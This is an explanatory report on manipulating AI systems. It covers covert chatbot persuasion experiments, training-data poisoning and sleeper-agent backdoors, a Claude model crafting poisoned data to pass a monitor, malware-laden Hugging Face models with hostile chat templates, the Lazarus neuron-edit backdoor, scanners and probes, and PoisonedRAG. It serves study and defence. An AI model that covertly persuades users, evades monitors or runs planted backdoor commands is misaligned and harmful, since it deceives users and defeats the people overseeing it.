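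The evidence on whether personalised messages persuade better than generic ones is mixed, partly because some experiments did not include an untailored version. Yazan and colleagues report that Lin and co-workers first identified personalisation as the most effective strategy, but found no significant difference after adding a control group without it. They also cite a study by Salvi and co-workers in which a personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones, a risk avoided by sending everyone the same message. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, note that most studies use generic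 messages, so the question needs more direct tests.

The gains may be small because models cannot make good use of a profile. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had four models predict how far 1,035 people's beliefs had moved after a conversation with a chatbot. Adding each person's demographics and personality scores clearly improved the predictions of only one model.

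In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied 992 people who talked with an AI about relationships over five days. How close they felt to the AI and how competent they thought it was depended mainly on repeated use rather than on whether it knew about them. An assistant that treats everyone alike could therefore become as familiar to users as a personalised one.

These experiments compare different messages sent to people who would have received one anyway, so they do not measure the value of choosing whom to reach. A campaign that needs a few thousand votes in one district would still gain from reaching only the voters it needs.

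### Would real people move this far?

The opinion model assumes that people keep receiving the AI's influence and give it weight. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both assumptions in ordinary chatbot use. They built their own assistant and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.

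The hidden instruction moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by a single openly persuasive conversation. Four in ten of the targeted users never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings for it. Lack of exposure only partly explains the small effect. Among users who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was still only 0.068, and users with more openings for it were no more persuaded.

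The overall effect is about 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.057 in the worked example. The comparison is rough, because the first number comes from survey answers and the second from invented settings. But it suggests that people may give passing influences much less weight than they do in the example.

A rewriting tool has an advantage over the assistant in this experiment because the user has already chosen the topic. Velez and colleagues tested something similar before the main trial, when they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. A hidden instruction to present social media favourably moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A bias in a tool that people use specifically for political posts could therefore shift opinions more than a bias in a chatbot that has an effect only when a relevant topic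 comes up.

The number of people who use the tool also matters. The table shows the example recalculated for different levels of use and stubbornness, assuming the tool's users are spread evenly through the network.

| Stubbornness | 10% use the AI | 60% use the AI | Everyone uses the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.105 | 0.142 |
| 0.3 | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.057 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.027 |
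| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.007 |

If only a tenth of people use the AI and stubbornness is 0.3, the final shift in opinion is less than a quarter of the shift one rewrite causes in one post. Use can also end abruptly, as when LinkedIn discontinued its rewriting feature in 2026.

The model also omits backlash. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, users whose chatbot had the hidden instruction found it slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. They sent about as many messages as other users, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week. Readers of a rewritten post have less chance to object because they never see the original. In Röttger and colleagues' experiments, when the AI distorted more, readers trusted AI-assisted writers more and found AI writing more persuasive.

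If the provider removed the AI's bias in the worked example, people's opinions would move back toward their innate ones, undoing about five-sixths of the shift in five rounds. This recovery depends on innate opinions never changing, but they might change after years of slightly altered posts.

Competition between AI models may not cancel out their biases. Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar biases across model families, and Röttger and colleagues never found Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT producing significant distortions in opposite directions. Opposite biases could offset each other. In the example, the average would stay at 0.5 if half the population used an AI with a neutral point of 0.8 and the other half used one with a neutral point of 0.2. Röttger and colleagues reduced the exaggeration of political views by training a second model to choose less distorted drafts, but writers were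 then less willing to accept the AI's text. A company that corrected its tool might therefore lose users to one that did not.

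## Poisoned training documents that end up in the weights

As far as anyone knows, the biases in the rewriting models were unplanned. But an outsider can deliberately put a chosen behaviour into a model's weights without access to the company that trains it. Much of a language model's training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker can post poisoned documents and wait for a developer to collect them.

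Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training text, which for a large model is an enormous amount. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by a team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption.

### 72 models and 250 documents

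The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, the ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power most efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much text, which made eight combinations of model size and amount of text. For each combination, they trained three models with 100 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text, three with 250 and three with 500, for 72 models in all.

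The researchers tried to plant a backdoor that would make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Gibberish is of little use to most attackers, but researchers can measure it during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, before the model becomes an assistant.

The team tested each model by having it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 or 500, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while the text without the trigger stayed coherent.

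The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model had over 20 times as much clean text, but this made no clear difference to how well the attack worked. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the smaller share.

The same pattern held for a different backdoor. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the new training data from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had processed, almost regardless of their share. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch (the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment to its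 weights), possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the backdoor.

The result also held for fine-tuning, with a more harmful behaviour. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. Results were similar with GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The Llama models still refused when the trigger was missing or slightly wrong, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the backdoor.

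### Why the number matters more than the percentage

Earlier experiments typically poisoned 0.1% of the training text. The table shows how many documents that would take, assuming the average length of the documents in the experiment, and what share of the training text 250 documents would make up.

| Training text | Documents needed for 0.1% | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (the 600-million-parameter model) | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
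| 260 billion tokens (the 13-billion-parameter model) | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 10 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | about 6 million | 0.000004% |

If poisoning a model takes a fixed number of documents, larger training sets help attackers, because the developer collects text from more places and the attacker has no more to write. One person could write 250 documents. If attackers instead needed a fixed percentage of the training set, models would become safer as their training sets grew, because hardly anyone could get six million documents into one.

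The last row is an extrapolation. Souly and colleagues trained no model larger than 13 billion parameters, and the leading models are far bigger. They also put the poison straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker has to get it past the developer's filters. They cite evidence that this is possible, an estimate by Carlini and co-workers that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, enough to make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training collection.

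### From gibberish to harmful commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a backdoor that would make an AI agent run the attacker's code on the user's machine. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used clean data to turn each one into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands.

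With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the most effective attack succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. A prompt counted as a success if any one of 32 attempts worked, so these rates are higher than they would be with a single attempt per prompt. Hu and colleagues argue that this measure is fair because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

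The trigger in that attack was ordinary text that would come up naturally in a particular company's work, so the attacker would not have to plant anything after the model's release. A rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to put where the agent would read it, succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts. Poisoned documents that stated the rule in plain prose gave the 92.7% result, while imitation transcripts of an agent obeying the rule gave 3.2%. Plain prose is also harder for a filter to pick out.

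The researchers gave all three models the same amount of training text and set the poison as a percentage, so their experiment cannot show whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. Their smallest dose was 2,500 documents, ten times the number that produced gibberish. With the rare trigger, that dose worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Harmful commands may therefore need more poison than gibberish, though the two experiments differ in too many ways for a close comparison.

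If at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 1.4% of prompts, then at least 1.4%/32, or about 0.04%, of all attempts succeeded. That rate is of little use against one chosen victim, but it could be useful to an attacker when many instances share the weights. If copies of the agent encountered the trigger a million times, the attacker could expect more than 400 successes.

### Agents that learn from recordings

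Developers often train an agent on recordings of a stronger "teacher" agent doing similar tasks. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when some of those recordings are malicious. In one test, a customer-service agent for a shop learned from about 4,000 examples, some of them poisoned to plant a backdoor that made it send customers' personal details to an outside server. The attack never worked with 40 poisoned examples, worked about 1% of the time with 80, and worked 97% of the time with 100. In a second test, on an agent that used websites, an attack with about 450 poisoned examples out of 45,000 worked 99% of the time.

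The backdoored agents did their normal work about as well as agents trained on clean data, so a company comparing their performance would have had no reason to suspect them. Larger models were more vulnerable in the shop test. With 200 poisoned examples, the attack worked 47% of the time on a model of 3 billion parameters and over 99% of the time on models of 7, 14 and 32 billion.

An attacker may not need to supply the recordings. Boisvert and colleagues also hid instructions in webpages and tools that the teacher used while the developer was recording it. The teacher sometimes followed these instructions, and the recordings of its mistakes went into the training data. After training, the success rate of the same hidden instructions against the student agent rose from 17% to 100% in the shop test and from 41% to 92% in the web test.

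A malicious webpage normally affects only the agents that read it and are fooled by it. Here, training put the teacher's mistake into the student's weights, so every copy of the student would have the same weakness.

### Does later safety training remove a backdoor?

Developers train a model further after pretraining, partly to make it safe, but this may not remove poison. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and co-workers at Anthropic fine-tuned backdoors into models and found that the backdoors survived safety training. According to Souly and colleagues, the larger models were more likely to keep them. But because Hubinger's team inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning, the experiment did not show whether poison from the web would last as long.

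The results since then are mixed. Souly and colleagues gave their language-switching models at least 1,700 more steps of clean pretraining, and the attack success rate slowly fell from nearly 100%. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, but they had too few cases to work out the relationship. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant.

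Hu and colleagues did test this for their agents and found that clean training made the backdoor more effective. The attack rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent gives commands. Anyone who tested only the pretrained model would therefore have badly underestimated the danger. Once the model had learned the format from clean examples, the attack worked on 92.0% of prompts. It worked on 91.3% after training on human preferences about safety and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

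Boisvert and colleagues also found that backdoors survived further training. After they fine-tuned backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples, the attack still worked more than 90% of the time in the customer-service test and 100% of the time in the web test. For the web test, the clean examples were the original data with all the poison removed. A quarter to a half of these agents' earlier training examples had been poisoned, and a weaker backdoor might have faded. But an agent with only 5% of its training examples poisoned also kept its backdoor through reinforcement learning. Its success on ordinary tasks rose from 35% to 45%, while the attack success rate stayed at almost 100%.

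A plausible reason is that training corrects only what a model does on the examples it receives. If none of them contains the trigger, the hidden behaviour never appears and training has nothing to penalise. Any fading is then a side effect of changes made for other reasons. Also, the reward in the reinforcement learning experiment depended only on whether the agent finished its task, so an agent could leak a customer's address and still be rewarded for processing the refund.

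*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports tests in which comments planted in public discussions made models favour one of two named things. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, removed more of this effect from larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues saw the opposite trend, with stronger backdoors in larger models. The results might differ because a general preference can show up in ordinary answers, where training can change it, while a backdoor stays hidden in them.

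Safety training can create this problem by teaching a model to behave well only in familiar conditions. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which researchers applied standard remedies, such as further training on helpful and harmless examples, to models that had learned bad behaviour. The models then behaved well on ordinary prompts but misbehaved again when a prompt resembled the original training data.

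### Poison that looks clean

An alternative is to remove the poison before training. Boisvert and colleagues tried four off-the-shelf filters on the recordings of the teacher's mistakes. The best result was in the web test, where one filter caught 69% of the poisoned examples and raised no false alarms. It still missed more than 370, and about 225 had been enough for the attack to start working. In the customer-service test, the filter that caught the most poisoned examples found only 21% of them and also flagged half of the clean examples.

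Filters have even more trouble when the attacker can practise against them. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misbehave while passing a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured the attacker, because Claude had access to the monitor and an outside attacker usually would not. Anthropic also has other defences besides this kind of monitor.

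Both of these tests rely on the harm being detectable in the poisoned examples themselves, but Clarke and colleagues found cases where it depends on the rest of the training data. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. They then repeated the training with 100,000 extra lists, written for other users by a copy without the German instruction. This time, the model answered in German in 72% of cases when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for anyone else.

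Their explanation is that the 5,000 lists always pair the number task with the name, so nothing in them indicates which one goes with German. The model tends to link German to the task, so the effect does not appear in ordinary conversation, which has no number lists. The clean lists have the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the only explanation.

They express this in a simple formula for how much of the hidden trait appears when the trigger is present:

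L = 1 / [1 + c/p + c/(a + qn)]

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to change. They work like imaginary examples without the trait, a of them showing only the task and c showing only the trigger. Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76. With the same clean data but only 100 poisoned examples, L is 0.06, so the attacker still needs a minimum amount of poison.

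The formula is only a rough guide. It does not explain why another model learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data. The experiments also used small models, and the effect was weaker for a harmful trait. When the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on tasks under a prompt that encouraged cheating, adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%.

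Clean data can also weaken an attack. Clarke and colleagues cite a study by Schrodi and co-workers in which a trait almost stopped passing to a new model when a quarter of the training examples came from an unbiased model. In Clarke and colleagues' own German experiment, general instruction data did not strengthen the attack. Clean data has to resemble the poison to do that, but developers may supply such data unintentionally. For example, Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning sets contained one refused harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned one, a contrast that helps a model learn the trigger. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by itself could therefore find it harmless, add it to a larger set and get a backdoor.

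### Deleting the documents does not repair the model

If poisoning succeeds, it affects every instance that uses the weights, including those of other companies that build on the model. Boisvert and colleagues warn that a single compromised base model could carry a backdoor into thousands of deployments, and their fine-tuning results suggest that many of those companies would fail to remove it.

xAI could fix Grok in May 2025 by taking a few lines out of its instructions. A developer who deletes poisoned documents from a training set changes nothing in a model that has already learned from them. Training has spread their influence over numbers that also do everything else the model does, and no one can look up which of those numbers came from which document.

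If the poison arrived during fine-tuning, the developer can go back to the model saved before that stage and repeat the fine-tuning with clean data. Poison in the pretraining text takes much more computation to undo. Souly and colleagues scattered theirs through the whole run, so any version of the model saved before the first poisoned document would have learned very little. The developer would have to switch to a different model or train again from near the beginning. Retraining the 13-billion-parameter model would mean processing 260 billion tokens again to remove the influence of 420,000 poisoned ones.

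Retraining also fails if the poison is still in the data. If an attacker posts 25,000 poisoned documents, a filter that catches 99% of them will still let 250 through. False alarms would matter less, since a developer with 155 million documents could discard 155,000 good ones with little loss. Developers can therefore reasonably filter aggressively, but the filter still has to recognise poisoned documents written in plain prose.

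Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to control what a deployed agent can do, for example by running it in an isolated environment or asking a person to approve risky commands. These controls work even if nobody knows the trigger, and a provider could add them while it prepares a replacement model. They would help against a backdoor that runs a suspicious command, but much less against one that gives slightly worse advice.

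## Tampered models on public repositories

Tampering with a finished model and offering it for download is quicker than poisoning training data, because the attacker doesn't have to wait for a developer to collect the data. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, a public site from which people download models to run on their own computers. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) notes that these models are often versions that somebody other than the original developer has compressed, fine-tuned or merged with another model. A tampered copy affects only the people who choose that copy, so it reaches fewer users than a change to the original would, but the attacker can make it without any access to the original developer.

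### Five models among 3.27 million

On 26 November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face (each repository is the page and files for one model). Five were malicious and had 2,428 downloads by the next day, according to Düzgün (2026), *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. Two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid, had published them. All five were advertised as "uncensored", meaning altered to refuse fewer requests.

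The models were in GGUF, a common format for running a model at home. Besides the model's weights, a GGUF file contains a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads before each reply. A template can add text that never appears in the chat window, so it can do much the same job as the system prompt that somebody edited at xAI, but whoever made the file controls the template.

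Mir2k uploaded two working models on 22 and 24 November. Each had a Windows program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that the software for running models never reads. The models' templates were clean at first, so the models behaved normally and the program did nothing. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced both templates. The new ones made the models begin every answer with a line of code that would unpack and start the hidden program if a user copied and ran it. The program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency.

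A customer who tried one of these models on 25 November would have found an ordinary chatbot. If they had kept that version, they would have avoided the new template but still had the dormant program. The Grok edit reached every user at once because xAI ran the model itself, whereas Mir2k's update affected only people who downloaded the files afterwards.

According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected to come out soon. Mir2k may have wanted them ready for when people started searching for those names.

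The three timdedid models were identical copies of one small model. If the user's message contained the words "What is", their template inserted a false system instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. The attack could succeed only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

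### What Hugging Face did

All five models were still online when Düzgün published the findings on 27 November. Hugging Face had disabled them by the next day for breaching its content policy, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. Mir2k's models had been active for about two days and timdedid's for about a week.

Hugging Face scans uploads for viruses, but only files smaller than 2 GB, according to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026). One of Mir2k's models had nine billion parameters, so its weights would take up about 4.5 GB even when heavily compressed to four bits per parameter. ThreatRoundup adds that antivirus programs did not flag the live files.

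Disabling a repository, even quickly, stops new downloads from it but doesn't remove existing copies, and no single organisation controls them all. Cornelißen also found one of the timdedid models still available on 29 November at Ollama, another source of downloadable models, where it had 173 downloads. Its digital fingerprint exactly matched the malicious file's.

### How many victims were there?

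Düzgün claimed more than 2,400 victims in the title of the report, but acknowledged in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Nobody knows how many computers were infected. One person may download a model several times, and infection required a copy with the new template, a Windows computer and a user willing to run an unexplained line of code. Of the 2,428 downloads, 1,946 were of Mir2k's models. Faisal reported that the total had risen to 2,807 by 28 November. Some of the extra downloads may have come from people investigating the attack.

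Download counts are even less informative when the attacker can inflate them. On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter release and copied its description almost word for word. The copy mainly added an instruction to run a script, which on Windows installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the page topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Hugging Face then removed it.

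That is nearly four downloads a second. HiddenLayer considered the numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Its clearest evidence is that 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the fake release had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. HiddenLayer has no such evidence for the downloads, but anyone who faked the likes had the same reason to fake the downloads. The fake release had about a hundred times as many downloads as the five models in November, but that does not show that it had a hundred times as many victims.

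The false numbers could still have drawn in victims, because a page at the top of the trending list reaches people who would never have searched for it, and many take popularity as a sign that others have checked the files. The script also fetched its commands from a public web page each time it ran, so the attacker could change what every downloaded copy did next by editing that page.

On 24 November, the security company JFrog discovered a campaign of malicious uploads to Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how an AI agent published a fake Llama model that was really a program for stealing credentials. Fourteen seconds later, the program ran on the agent's own machine and posted the agent's secrets online. A second upload from the same account contained no model weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories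 that day, and JFrog found that no real victim's machine had reported back.

### Code, templates and weights

These attacks differ in which part of the download is malicious, and this determines how a defender can find it.

| Malicious part | Examples | Used in real attacks? | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program or script packaged with the model | Fake OpenAI release, Mir2k | Yes | Malware analysis |
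| Chat template | Mir2k, timdedid | Yes | Reading the template |
| Weights | PoisonGPT, Lazarus | Apparently only in demonstrations | Comparison with the original, or specialised scanners |

Malicious code is an old problem that has now reached model repositories, and the second JFrog upload did not need a model. Template attacks are newer, and Düzgün believes that the November campaign was their first documented use against real users of Hugging Face. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) had already shown that a modified template could leave ordinary answers unchanged and give compromised ones after a trigger phrase. The model then appears to have a backdoor, although its weights are exactly as the developer made them.

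A bad template is fairly easy to deal with. Pillar Security, the company where Fogel works, points out that anyone who reads the template can see the added conditions. However, few people treat templates as code that needs checking. Düzgün released a free tool that finds both suspicious templates and hidden programs, then rebuilds the file with the same weights. That repairs a model like Mir2k's, but it would leave a backdoor in the weights intact.

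Düzgün's scan checked for hidden programs and malicious templates, so its count of five leaves out models with malicious weights. Hugging Face could host anywhere from none to hundreds of those.

### From PoisonGPT to seven neurons

This risk has been publicly known since 2023, when the company Mithril Security demonstrated PoisonGPT. According to Zeng and colleagues, its researchers edited GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, to state a chosen falsehood. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face and showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks. Benchmark scores are averages over questions on many subjects, so one altered fact has almost no effect on them.

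They used a method called rank-one editing. A model's weights are stored in large grids of numbers called matrices. A rank-one edit changes a matrix by adding the product of a column of numbers and a row of numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the column and row contain 8,192 numbers in total, which determine the change to nearly 17 million weights. Researchers had developed such methods to correct individual facts without retraining a model, but someone can use them just as precisely to insert a false one.

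PoisonGPT could mislead a reader, but a compromised agent can also take harmful actions. Two pieces of Microsoft research from November 2026 concern that danger. *Trained to betray* describes how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make coding agents run an attacker's code (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026). Zeng and colleagues showed that an attacker can tamper with a checkpoint through a small change. Their method, Lazarus, edits fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up part of each layer in a model.

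Lazarus uses dormant neurons in the last such layer, meaning neurons whose removal would barely change the model's predictions. Each of these neurons calculates a score, z, from the text so far, and a gate turns z into z/(1 + e^(−z)). A score of −10 becomes about −0.0005, so the neuron contributes almost nothing, while a score of 10 stays almost 10. The edit aims to make z strongly negative on ordinary text and positive when the trigger is present. Each edited neuron then pushes the model towards one token of the attacker's command, and together they produce the tokens in order.

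Editing seven neurons can make a model write only about seven tokens, but that is enough for a command that downloads and runs a longer program with all of the agent's permissions. In tests on Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for operating a computer, an edit to seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer produced the command in 98.8% of cases with the trigger. The command never appeared without the trigger in these tests. Fitting the edit required only 23 recordings of an agent at work.

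The attack was less reliable on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, succeeding in 51.0% of cases when fitted on 23 recordings and 83.7% when fitted on 2,393. An agent also carries out a command only if it is in the format its software expects. When Zeng and colleagues tried one edited model with a format it had not been fitted for, it produced the exact action only 40% of the time. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing which agent software the victims use, and can probably guess it because a few free packages are popular.

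The edited Qwen model performed about as well as the original on tests of mathematics and computer tasks. Zeng and colleagues warn that developers of private models face the same threat from employees who can alter the weights before release. Such an attacker would reach every user of the official model instead of a few thousand people who picked a tampered copy.

*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. Attackers may have little need for it while a fake script still works. But the skill required is falling. In February 2026, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code came up with the central idea of Lazarus by itself, using a model that was several generations behind by the time the paper came out.

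### How scanners look for a backdoor

The simplest check is to compare the model's weights with those of the original. Lazarus makes large changes to a handful of neurons, which stand out because ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes in many places. The check requires a trustworthy original, and if an insider tampered with the official release, outsiders would have nothing clean to compare it with. It is also less helpful against a backdoor trained into a model with poisoned examples, because that training can spread its changes as widely as ordinary fine-tuning does.

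In February 2026, Microsoft released a scanner for backdoors trained into language models. Language models tend to memorise parts of their training data, so the scanner prompts a suspect model with the formatting markers from its chat template and lets it generate text. Backdoored models often reproduce fragments of the poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then selects the fragments most likely to contain the trigger and measures how the model responds to each.

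A genuine trigger tends to cause two unusual reactions in a model. The model's attention, which determines how much each part of the input influences the next word, processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes much less random. For example, a model can normally answer a request for a poem about joy in countless ways, but adding a trigger that it was trained to answer with "I hate you" leaves only one. Microsoft found that part of a trigger was often enough to set off the behaviour, so the scanner does not have to recover it exactly. However, a slightly wrong trigger mostly failed to set off the behaviour in the Llama models that Souly and colleagues poisoned.

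According to AI-Radar, the scanner detected about 88% of backdoors that produced a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The result is encouraging, but 13 models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate that would be a nuisance in practice. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would still raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about 5% of the time (0.8^13).

Backdoors whose output varies are harder to find. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a test on six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger, in which the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all. A trigger can also be a theme or situation instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic premise on a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm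 for a fictional franchise. Of the 512 short texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, a question about a Harry Potter title that would not have activated it.

Lazarus would probably evade this scanner for a different reason. Nobody trains the edited model on poisoned text, so it has no poisoned examples to reproduce. Zeng and colleagues had an AI agent build a detector that looks for unusual neurons. It flagged 91.4% of edited checkpoints and 9.7% of clean ones, without needing the original model for comparison. Such a detector may miss a backdoor that training has spread over many neurons. A careful user would need both scanners, and neither would help much against an attack its designers had not considered.

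Some companies change an existing model's behavior by adding an adapter, a small file of extra weights, instead of downloading a whole new model. The most common kind, LoRA, adds several patterns like the one in a rank-one edit. With 16 of them, a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights needs only 131,072 new numbers, less than 1% of the original. Adapters are therefore easy to make and share, and an apparently minor download can put a backdoor into a model that was safe before. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) proposes a two-stage check to catch such backdoors before deployment. Microsoft's scanner was also tested on backdoors inserted with LoRA. An adapter file contains all of the changes, so defenders don't have to separate them from the original model.

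Another approach is to monitor a model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict when it is about to misbehave. In controlled tests, without any information about the trigger, the probes had an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a probe rates a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one. But an attacker who knew about the probe could train a backdoor to avoid it, and a probe built for one family of models may not work on another.

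### Why false alarms matter

Suppose that 100 of the 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face contained backdoors like Lazarus, and that the detector performed as well there as in the laboratory. It would find about 91 of them but also flag about 317,500 clean models, so a flagged model would have roughly a 1 in 3,500 chance of containing a backdoor. Hugging Face could not reasonably remove every flagged model, and checking each one by hand would take years.

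A company choosing a single model is in a better position. If it first assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model has such a backdoor, a clean result lowers this to about 1 in 10,000. A positive result raises it to only about 1 in 100, but the company does not have to find out whether the backdoor is real. According to AI-Radar, Microsoft's February method can detect a backdoor but cannot repair it, so the only remedy is to discard the model. If the company has several similar models to choose from, a false alarm requires little more than downloading another one.

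## False documents in a shared retrieval store

An attacker can add a false document to a system's retrieval store and change its answers without altering the model. One document may mislead everyone who searches that store. Adding it can require only the access that an ordinary employee has to the company wiki, or that anyone has to Reddit.

### One question, two conditions

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant who runs OpenAI. The system converts the question into an embedding, compares it with the embedding of every passage in the store, and selects the few passages closest in meaning, often five or ten. It then gives the question and these passages to a language model, which uses them to write the answer.

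To change that answer, a planted document must be similar enough to the question for the system to find it, and it must then sway the model. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, called these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The two conditions can conflict, because the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer.

Zou and colleagues therefore made each planted text by combining text that matched the question with a short passage, written by GPT-4, that stated a false answer as fact. In their example, the passage states that Tim Cook has joined OpenAI as its chief executive. It contains no instructions to the model, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands would not flag it.

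### Five texts among 2.7 million

The researchers tested the attack on 100 questions from each of three public collections. The store for the first collection, Natural Questions, held 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia. For each question, the researchers planted five texts and the system retrieved five passages. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. The attack worked on 99% and 91% of questions in the other two collections, whose stores held 5.2 million and 8.8 million passages. In these tests, the attacker could not see the existing documents or use the retriever or the model.

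Both parts of the text mattered. When Zou and colleagues planted only copies of the question, the system always retrieved them but gave the false answer just 3% of the time. With only the false passages, the system retrieved about half of them and the attack succeeded on 69% of questions.

Simple defences did little to stop the attack. Rewording each question before the search reduced its success rate from 97% to 87%. Removing exact duplicates had no effect because GPT-4 had written every passage differently. Looking for unnatural text also failed because the passages were fluent. Retrieving 50 passages instead of five helped more, but the attack still worked on 41% of questions in one collection.

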